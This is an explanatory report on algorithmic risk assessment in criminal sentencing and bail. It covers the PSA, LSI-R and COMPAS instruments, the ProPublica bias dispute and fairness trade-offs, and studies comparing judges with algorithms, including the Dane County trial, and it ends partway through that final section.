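# Human oversight and automated decisions in criminal sentencing

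## How algorithms are used in sentencing, and who makes the final decision

Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries use statistical formulas called risk assessment instruments. These turn facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into a score that estimates the chance of reoffending or missing a court date. Judges see the scores when they sentence and when they set bail (the conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial), and parole boards see them when they consider releasing a prisoner early. A human nearly always makes the final decision. Lawyers and social scientists disagree about how much weight the score should carry and whether a judge should be free to set it aside.

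Ugwudike (2025), in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, traces the method behind these algorithms to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 looked for facts that were associated with success or failure on parole, tested them on past cases and built a scoring tool from them. Similar formulas spread through British and other courts from the 1990s onwards.

### What a judge decides at sentencing

After a conviction, the judge chooses the kind of punishment (prison, probation, a fine or compulsory treatment), its length and its conditions. Legal systems generally recognise four purposes of sentencing. Desert means matching the punishment to the gravity of the crime and the offender's blame for it. Deterrence means discouraging the offender and other people from similar crimes. Incapacitation means confining the offender to prevent further crime, and rehabilitation tries to change the offender so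 that they are less likely to reoffend.

A risk score is directly relevant to incapacitation. It is also somewhat relevant to rehabilitation, because several instruments record problems, such as addiction, that treatment might address. It does not show how much punishment the crime deserves or whether a severe sentence would deter other people.

These purposes can conflict in a single case. A 19-year-old usually gets a higher risk score than a 50-year-old with the same record, yet many judges consider a teenager less to blame. An elderly man convicted of murder may pose almost no risk and still deserve a long sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, therefore separates a judge's prediction from the judge's decision, which may also reflect retribution and deterrence. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender has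 not necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail decisions are easier to check against later events in some places, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk of flight or of a new arrest.

### The main instruments

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in bail decisions, is among the simplest of these tools. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, an organisation that helps American courts use the tool, lists nine factors covering age, current offence, criminal history and past court appearances. A fixed, public point system converts them into scores for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA from about 750,000 past cases. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the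 results rounded to whole numbers.

Such a tool can need very little arithmetic. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces an earlier formula of twelve questions that Kentucky used for bail from March 2011 to July 2013. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, a past conviction for escape three, a history of drug or alcohol abuse two, and a past felony conviction one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

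A defendant with a pending case (7 points), no verified local address (2), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, the top of the moderate band. One past felony conviction would raise the score to 14 and change the label to high risk. Judges saw only the label, so they could not tell this defendant from one who had scored 6.

Many probation services and sentencing courts use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which dates from 1995. It requires an interview, and the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)* puts the time needed at 30 to 45 minutes. Only ten of the LSI-R's 54 questions concern criminal history. The other 44 deal with work and education, money, family, housing, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, emotional health, and attitudes.

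COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best known of the three, largely because of a dispute over racial bias. Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed it in 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes 41 scales. The two main risk scales cover general and violent reoffending, and others describe needs such as unstable housing or financial problems. The software compares a person's raw score with the scores of a norm group, a reference sample of people in prison, in jail or on probation, and reports the result as a decile from 1 to 10. Deciles 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high. In the guide's example, a person with a score of 4 looks less risky than 60% of the norm group and riskier than 30%.

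A decile ranks a person against others in a norm group and does not give their probability of reoffending. A person in the eighth decile might have a 40% or a 70% chance of reoffending, depending on the norm group. Each agency chooses its own norm group, so the same answers can produce different deciles in different places.

Most of these tools are ordinary statistics, though news coverage often describes them all as artificial intelligence. In machine learning, a computer fits many candidate formulas to past data and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers disagree about COMPAS. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi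 cite reconstructions in which it behaves much like a weighted sum. Equivant releases too little documentation for outsiders to be certain. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as machine learning, since Ugwudike includes logistic regression.

### Four ways to divide the decision

A score has an effect only when somebody acts on it. Albright distinguishes four arrangements, in order of increasing reliance on the algorithm. In the second, the algorithm provides a prediction, which states how likely an event is. In the third, it provides a recommendation, which attaches an action to the prediction. Choosing that action involves a value judgment, so two legislatures could accept the same forecast of a 20% risk, and one could recommend release while the other recommended jail.

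| Arrangement | What the judge receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The case file and the parties' arguments | Courts without a risk assessment instrument |
| Prediction | A score or risk label as well | Kentucky bail before June 2011; COMPAS scores in Wisconsin sentencing reports |
| Prediction and recommendation | A score and a suggested action | Kentucky bail after June 2011; Virginia sentencing for nonviolent crimes |
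| Binding rule | Nothing, or no choice about the outcome | Kentucky's release of some arrested people before any hearing |

Kentucky gave its risk formula a larger role in bail decisions without changing the formula itself. In the months before June 2011, the formula rated 90% of cases low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it passed a law recommending no money bail for both groups, though judges could still require it.

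The PSA produces scores but no recommendation. Local officials then write a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that links scores to suggested conditions of release. Two counties that use the same PSA can therefore suggest different conditions for identical defendants, but APPR stresses that the judge makes the final decision in both. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have introduced the PSA statewide.

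Risk assessment is common at sentencing in the United States. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to their study of Virginia, list 27 states that use some form of it and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. These practices vary widely. Colorado's entry concerns only sex offenders, and New York encourages risk assessment without requiring it. The evidence for eleven of the 27 states is a 2014 law review article, so some entries may be out of date. Virginia goes further than most because its instrument identifies low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes and recommends an alternative to prison for them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score if they explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

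In England and Wales, a probation officer gives the judge a pre-sentence report that contains the risk scores, some of them from a system called OASys, and proposes a sentence. Ugwudike cites official figures showing that in 2022 courts imposed immediate custody in 89% of the cases where the report proposed it. That figure measures how often courts agreed with officers who had seen the scores. It doesn't show how much the scores influenced the officers, or whether the judges would have chosen prison anyway. Australia, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland use the LSI-R or its successor.

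### Whether any court sentences without a judge

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that a human adjudicator makes the final decision in practice, with or without an algorithm. Albright also describes human control as the norm. There is no good evidence that any court now fully delegates criminal sentencing to an algorithm, with no judge in the case.

Both statements rest mainly on American experience. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also excluded fully automated adjudication from their review, so it may have missed an exception abroad. Neither work tests the widely circulated claims that courts in China, Malaysia or Estonia have handed decisions to software, so those claims remain unverified here.

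Sentencing has come closest to full delegation through binding guidelines, which confined judges to a range set by a written formula, although a judge still heard the case and established the facts. Bail offers a clearer example of delegation. Staff at Kentucky Pretrial Services, the state agency that interviews arrested people, release some of them on fixed criteria without contacting a judge. The program, still in force in 2026, covers people with low to moderate risk scores whose charges are nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours or certain felonies of the lowest class.

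The Kentucky rule automatically releases people who meet its criteria and sends everyone else to a judge, so the formula alone never keeps anyone in jail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that automatic release reduced total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Because these results concern low-level arrests and a few weeks or months of liberty before trial, they are weak evidence about what would happen if a formula could impose years in prison.

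### How researchers measure a score's errors

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people and 300 of them later reoffend. The base rate, the share of the group recorded as reoffending, is 30%. The court labels 400 people high risk, and 200 of them reoffend. The other 200 are false positives, people labeled high risk who do not reoffend. Of the 600 people labeled low risk, 100 reoffend, and these are the false negatives.

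The labels were right for 700 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 70%. A court that called everybody low risk would also have been right 700 times. A court therefore learns little about the quality of the labels from accuracy alone, and the problem gets worse as reoffending gets rarer.

Raising the cutoff for a high-risk label reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No statistical method can determine the right balance, because that depends on how bad it is to imprison someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who commits a crime. McKay points out that mistakes come to light only after lenient decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

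A risk score is calibrated if people reoffend at about the rate it predicts. For example, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should reoffend. A judge who reads "10%" on a report relies on the score being calibrated, but very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC does not depend on any cutoff, which makes it convenient for comparing instruments. However, it does not measure calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual reoffending rates. Halving every predicted probability would make accurate predictions too low but leave the AUC unchanged.

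Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the main results:

- For six bail instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, a systematic review found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.
- For nine sentencing instruments, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, and 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.
- An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

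An AUC of 0.70 means that the score ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly, which is clearly better than chance but leaves much uncertainty about any one person. The narrower range in the larger studies suggests that small samples produced some of the extreme values, including the 0.42, which is worse than chance.

Virginia's sentencing instrument has an AUC of 0.579, near the bottom of the range. To test whether a better formula would help, Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees (here 1,000), and gave it more detailed information, including exact age, fuller criminal records and race. Its AUC was barely higher, at 0.591. They attribute the low figures to the people being scored, all convicted of low-level nonviolent offences. A 70-year-old leaving prison after four decades is easy to rank as lower risk than a 19-year-old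 convicted on a drug charge, but Virginia's pool contains few pairs like this. Stevenson and Doleac regard 0.591 as close to the ceiling for this group, so replacing the state's simple point system with machine learning would have removed very little of its error.

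## How a risk score can be wrong or biased

Risk scores are wrong partly because human behaviour is hard to predict. The rest of the error comes from people's mistakes and choices, which affect what the court record contains, which facts the formula counts, what outcome it predicts, and where officials set the cutoff.

### From the court record to the recommendation

A risk score starts from a criminal record, and records contain mistakes. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes matching scores to court files by name and date of birth. Some files had the wrong name or date, which led to mismatches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. These errors were in the reporters' matching, not in the scores, but a court that looks up records in the same way can make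 the same mistake. If a clerk put another person's felony conviction in the file of the Kentucky bail defendant with 13 points, he would move from moderate to high risk.

An accurate record can also mislead, because it reflects what the police did as well as what the person did. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana, but police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. Suppose that 9 of the Kentucky defendant's 13 points come from a misdemeanour marijuana conviction (2 points) and a pending marijuana charge (7 points). An otherwise identical defendant who used marijuana just as often but was never caught would score 4 and count as low risk.

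Risk assessment instruments generally leave race out, but many of the facts they use are correlated with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give age and ZIP code as examples. Black defendants in American data are younger on average, so they receive extra points for youth more often. ProPublica reported that the COMPAS formula includes education and employment. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them record needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

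Leaving out a characteristic can also cause errors. Among Broward County defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. The same label therefore overstated the women's risk relative to the men's. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it.

The formula may also predict the wrong outcome. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data usually show only whom the police arrested. According to FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. So some people recorded as law-abiding have probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will exaggerate that group's share of crime.

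Adding information to a risk score can make it worse at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai borrow an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel about two people who behave alike, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be caught, so adding the neighbourhood to the formula would improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime.

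Predicting other outcomes also has drawbacks. *Digitalizing Discrimination* (Huda, 2025), a prize-winning student essay, points out that a conviction requires proof while an arrest requires only suspicion. But an evaluation of OASys, a British system that predicts convictions, found that its accuracy could still differ by race. An instrument could instead predict only violent crime, which is closer to what the public fears but much rarer. ProPublica found that only 389 (20%) of the 1,986 people rated medium or high risk on COMPAS's separate violence score had a new arrest for a violent offence within two years.

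Officials then have to choose a cutoff for high risk. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If a false negative costs *k* times as much, a court minimises the expected cost by treating people as high risk when their chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The cutoff is about 28% if *k* is 2.6 and about 6% if *k* is 15. A person with a 20% risk would be high risk only under the second cutoff.

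Finally, someone uses the label to set a sentence, but even an accurate forecast does not measure blame. Huda adopts the legal scholar Michael Tonry's argument that sentencing by prediction violates proportionality because people equally to blame for the same crime receive different punishments. On this view, a more accurate forecast does not help, because the objection is to punishing people for crimes they have not committed.

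### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its main test of errors covered 7,214 of them. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. The scores were for bail decisions, but the dispute over them soon became the standard example in debates about sentencing.

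ProPublica's news story opened the subject with two people whom COMPAS had misjudged in opposite directions. Borden, rated high risk, had no new charges. Prater, rated low risk, was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Two cases cannot show a pattern, but the wider data did:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share labeled higher risk among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
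| False negative rate: share labeled low risk among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest among people labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate: share of the whole group with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

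The developer, equivant, relied on the third row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for Black and white people, since about six in ten people with that label in each group had a new arrest. Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration at each score and found that COMPAS also passed that test.

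Some critics also thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low. But when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger relative gap than at the lower cutoff.

Another ProPublica result is less certain. After adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score. But they grouped age into only three bands. Black defendants tend to be younger, and COMPAS may distinguish ages more finely than those bands do, so some of the remaining gap could reflect age.

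Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data. ProPublica dropped people without a new arrest if it had followed them for less than two years, but did not apply the same rule to people who had reoffended. This makes the base rates in the table too high, which also inflates the positive predictive values. The false positive rates should be unaffected, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

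### Why both sides could be right

The two sides measured different things. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had received the wrong label. Northpointe started with the people labeled higher risk and asked how many reoffended. Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together by an identity that holds for any instrument with a high-risk and a low-risk label:

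FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk.
- p is the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labeled low risk.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the instrument correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct labels by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

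Suppose an instrument has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend, and the instrument labels 300 of them high risk. Those 300 are 60% of all the high-risk labels, so the other 200 labels are false positives. Since 500 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40%.

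In the second group the base rate is 30%. The instrument correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders high-risk and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders high-risk, a false positive rate of about 17%. In both groups, 60% of the people with a high-risk label reoffend, and the instrument misses 40% of reoffenders. But non-reoffenders in the first group are more than twice as likely to receive a high-risk label as those in the second.

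When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect instrument cannot have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate for both. COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs, so its error rates had to differ. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues reached a closely related result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

Unequal error rates matter most when the label directly determines the punishment. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every high-risk person the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the high-risk label added twelve months, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black people who did not reoffend served about two and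 a half months longer on average than white people who did not.

The gap in false positives extends beyond people with long records. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

The identity shows that ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures are compatible. It doesn't show which kind of equality the law should require, and it uses the recorded base rates without correcting for errors in them. If the difference between those rates, 51% and 39%, partly reflects where police make arrests, then COMPAS's equal reliability is partly reliability at predicting arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova acknowledges that all these comparisons could be misleading if the chances of getting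 caught are unequal.

### Whether a fairer score makes the public less safe

Developers can make an instrument treat groups more equally by adding a fairness constraint, a rule that its predictions must satisfy. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) argued that satisfying the common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. With one cutoff for everybody, a court detains the people with the highest predicted risk. To treat groups more equally, it would have to release some of those people or detain others with lower predicted risk.

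Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject this conclusion. They argue that the supposed drawback is lower accuracy in predicting rearrest, and that arrests are racially biased. A constraint could therefore make an instrument worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime.

As their first piece of evidence, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare Black defendants with similar defendants of other races in the COMPAS data. Across several methods of weighting and matching, Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19% higher. They interpret this as an effect of race, but their list of variables contains no count of prior offences, so differences in criminal history could explain part of the gap.

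Some researchers argue that common prediction models amplify bias. COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk 2.07 times as often as other defendants, and a logistic regression trained on those scores raised the ratio to 2.66. This shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS can exaggerate the disparity in its scores, but it is not evidence that COMPAS exaggerates the disparity in arrests.

The most relevant test applied two fairness constraints and compared the predictions with later arrests. The first constraint required the same share of low-risk labels in each group, and the second aimed at equal error rates. The article counts a low-risk label as the "positive" result, so its false positives are false negatives in the usual sense. In the usual terms, the results for 1,244 people were:

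| Model | False positives | False negatives | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no constraint | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| First test, equal shares of low-risk labels | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Second test, no constraint | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Second test, constraint on error rates | 39 | 261 | 76% |

Under the first constraint, the model achieved equality by labeling almost everyone low risk. Only 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others kept a high-risk label. Labeling everyone low risk would have been right 65% of the time, so the constrained model had lost nearly all its ability to identify future arrests.

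The second result is better evidence for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which fits an argument they take from Black and colleagues that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well, and that some of them treat groups more equally. But false positives fell by 102 while false negatives rose by 110, so the court would have exchanged one kind of error for the other. False positive rates also remained unequal, at 7.5% for Black people and 2.7% for everyone else.

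The harm to the public from those 110 extra false negatives would depend on what the people had done. If police had arrested them wrongly or for trivial conduct, releasing them would do little harm. But biased police can also catch guilty Black people while overlooking equally guilty white people. In that case the Black defendants' arrests reflect real offending, and the right correction would raise the scores of the white offenders whom police missed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no measure of actual offending, so they cannot tell these possibilities apart. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

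The evidence of biased arrests is clearest for drugs. Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. This supports the claim that accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor measure of safety, but it does not establish that fairness constraints come without trade-offs.

### Which remedy fits which error

When a score is wrong because the person's record contains a false conviction, someone has to remove the conviction and recalculate the score. Changing the formula would not help, because it would leave the false conviction in the file and alter the scores of thousands of people whose records are accurate.

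Group bias is visible only across many cases. A judge may know that the false positive rate is 45% among Black defendants, but she can't tell which of the people before her are the false positives. The remedy is recalibration, which changes the score's weights or cutoffs for all later cases. Whether and when a human should make that correction is a separate dispute.

Recalibrating a risk score means choosing which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level while keeping the same positive predictive value (PPV) would raise the Black false negative rate to about 70%. In at least some cases she prefers to let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Separate cutoffs would treat people with the same score differently because of their race, which raises legal problems in the United States. Cofone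 and Khern-am-nuai cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that an algorithm may lawfully use race to select which other facts to count.

If arrests are the wrong outcome to predict, recalibrating the score to the same arrest data only makes it better at forecasting arrests. The developer has to choose another outcome and build and test a new instrument. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest leaving out drug arrests because they are so racially skewed. Courts should not use a risk score to decide how much punishment a crime deserves, whatever outcome the score predicts. Huda would still use scores to assign people to treatment and services, where a false positive brings someone unneeded help instead of a longer sentence.

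## Whether an algorithm alone decides better than a judge

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the information that judges and algorithms use. Both use recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge also sees things that no database holds, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and some of these help to predict reoffending. But judges also react to things that predict very little, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. An algorithm deciding alone does better if these reactions do more harm than the extra information does good. Almost all the evidence comes from bail decisions.

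### Why the comparison is difficult

Courts can observe reoffending only in people who were free to reoffend. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an algorithm look better than it is.

Suppose 100 arrested people have identical records and therefore identical risk scores. For 50 of them, a relative comes to the hearing and offers a place to live. The judge releases those 50, and 5 are arrested again. The judge detains the other 50. If they had been released, 20 would have been arrested again, but nobody can observe that.

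An analyst who has only the court's data finds that people with this record have a 10% rearrest rate. The judge seems to have detained 50 low-risk people unnecessarily, and an algorithm that released all 100 would apparently add only 5 arrests. It would actually add 20, and the estimate is wrong because the data don't include the relatives. If the judge had instead detained people on a whim, the detained and released groups would have been alike and the estimate would have been right, but the analyst can't tell from the recorded data which of these happened.

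Judges have aims besides preventing crime. A judge might release a mother of three charged with shoplifting, who has a 35% chance of missing court, and detain a man charged with beating his partner, who has a 30% chance. If only missed court dates counted, the judge would have ranked them wrongly, but few people would call the decision a mistake.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that New York's bail statute concerns only the risk of missing court, while Arizona and Iowa also tell judges to weigh the risk of new crimes and other factors. A comparison based on one outcome is therefore fairer to judges in New York than elsewhere, though even there a judge may consider a defendant's children or job.

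### The early case for the algorithm

The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past bail cases using gradient boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They then simulated what would have happened if the city's courts had used the model.

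The researchers relied on the fact that defendants came before whichever judge was sitting, so strict and lenient judges saw similar groups of people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, let the algorithm detain the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how all 90 behaved, so they don't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges in this test.

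The best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the algorithm re-ranked all the defendants and decided whom to release. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people detained, or pretrial detention fell by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

This second simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers assumed that these people would have acted like released people with similar records. That assumption turned 20 arrests into 5 in the example of the 100 defendants. The simulation also assumes that judges never depart from the algorithm's choices. The "up to" figures are therefore best read as what a well-built algorithm might achieve under favourable assumptions.

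In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tested whether accurate predictions could explain each New York judge's decisions. He allowed for the possibility that judges had useful information missing from the data, and that they differed in how bad they thought it was to detain someone needlessly. Even with these allowances, accurate predictions could not explain the decisions of at least 20% of judges, which is strong evidence that these judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. It does not establish that an algorithm would do better across all cases, since a judge can make systematic errors in some cases and use valuable information in others.

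Laboratory studies from the same period compared algorithms with ordinary people. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants. Their predictions were right about two times in three, much like those of COMPAS. Lin and colleagues (2020) reproduced this result, but found that algorithms usually did better when reoffending was less common or when participants were not told after every answer whether they were right, as they had been in the earlier study. Judges seldom get such feedback. None of the participants was a judge with a defendant present, so these studies are now mostly of historical interest.

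### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial deals with selective labels more convincingly than a simulation. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues believe it was the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

The trial concerned the first hearing after an arrest. The judge could choose a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The county used a local table, the Decision Making Framework, to turn scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) into a recommendation for one or the other.

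A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even, though staff calculated the scores for every case. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

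Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They counted only each person's first case. The 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the full breakdown of decisions:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge had no printout (943 cases) | Judge had the printout (948 cases) |
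|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The left-hand column shows how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation that the judge never saw. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. A news article from Harvard University (2024) reported that the judge "rejected" the recommendations in 30% of cases, but that matches the rate of disagreement without the printout. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the printout was provided.

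One person seems to have made all these decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the printout. The Harvard article also mentions a single judge, as does the description of the trial's first analysis in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). "Judge" is used loosely here, because court officials called Commissioners hold these hearings and judges normally take over later, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The summary of the complete trial by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, refers to Commissioners in the plural but doesn't give a number.

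The trial covered only one Commissioner, who may have been unusually good or bad at the job, so it can show only whether an algorithm would have done better than that person. The New York simulation covered many judges, and Rambachan found that they differed.

### Whether the recommendation helped the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision a false positive if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who was then arrested again. Researchers can see the judge's false negatives in the data but not the false positives, because nobody knows whether the people who got cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond.

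Randomisation lets researchers measure the difference in false positives between two groups of cases without knowing how many false positives either group had. The groups are alike on average, so the same share of each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Those people are recorded as successes if they get a signature bond and are false positives if they get cash bail. A group with more recorded successes must therefore have correspondingly fewer false positives.

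The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data show how this works:

| Outcome | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |

With the printout, false negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points. Successes rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by the same amount. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, which is much too small a change to distinguish from chance. A standard calculation on these counts gives a range from 9 points fewer errors to more than 5 points more.

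Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method that adjusts for age, sex, race and criminal history. They also found no significant difference in false positives, false negatives or total errors, overall or within any group defined by race or sex. The printout did not measurably improve this judge's decisions, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The method depends on two assumptions that the trial's design does not fully guarantee. The first is that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Griffin and colleagues report that the lawyers could also see it, so some defendants may have learned their scores. The second is that seeing printouts in some cases does not change how the judge decides others. A judge who reads hundreds of them might start to follow the PSA's approach even in cases without a printout, which would understate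 the difference between the two groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a check on the earlier data that found no sign of this.

Results from the whole trial support the same conclusion. Griffin and colleagues found that the printout changed bail decisions in high-risk cases. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group had a new arrest, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

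The printout may have made decisions more consistent. In the first year of data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with a printout, an effect they call strong. Consistency is a benefit if similar people would otherwise be treated differently, but it does not make the decisions more accurate.

### Whether the algorithm would have done better alone

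In Dane County, the PSA algorithm never set a defendant's bail on its own. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate what would have happened if it had, because they knew what it recommended in every case.

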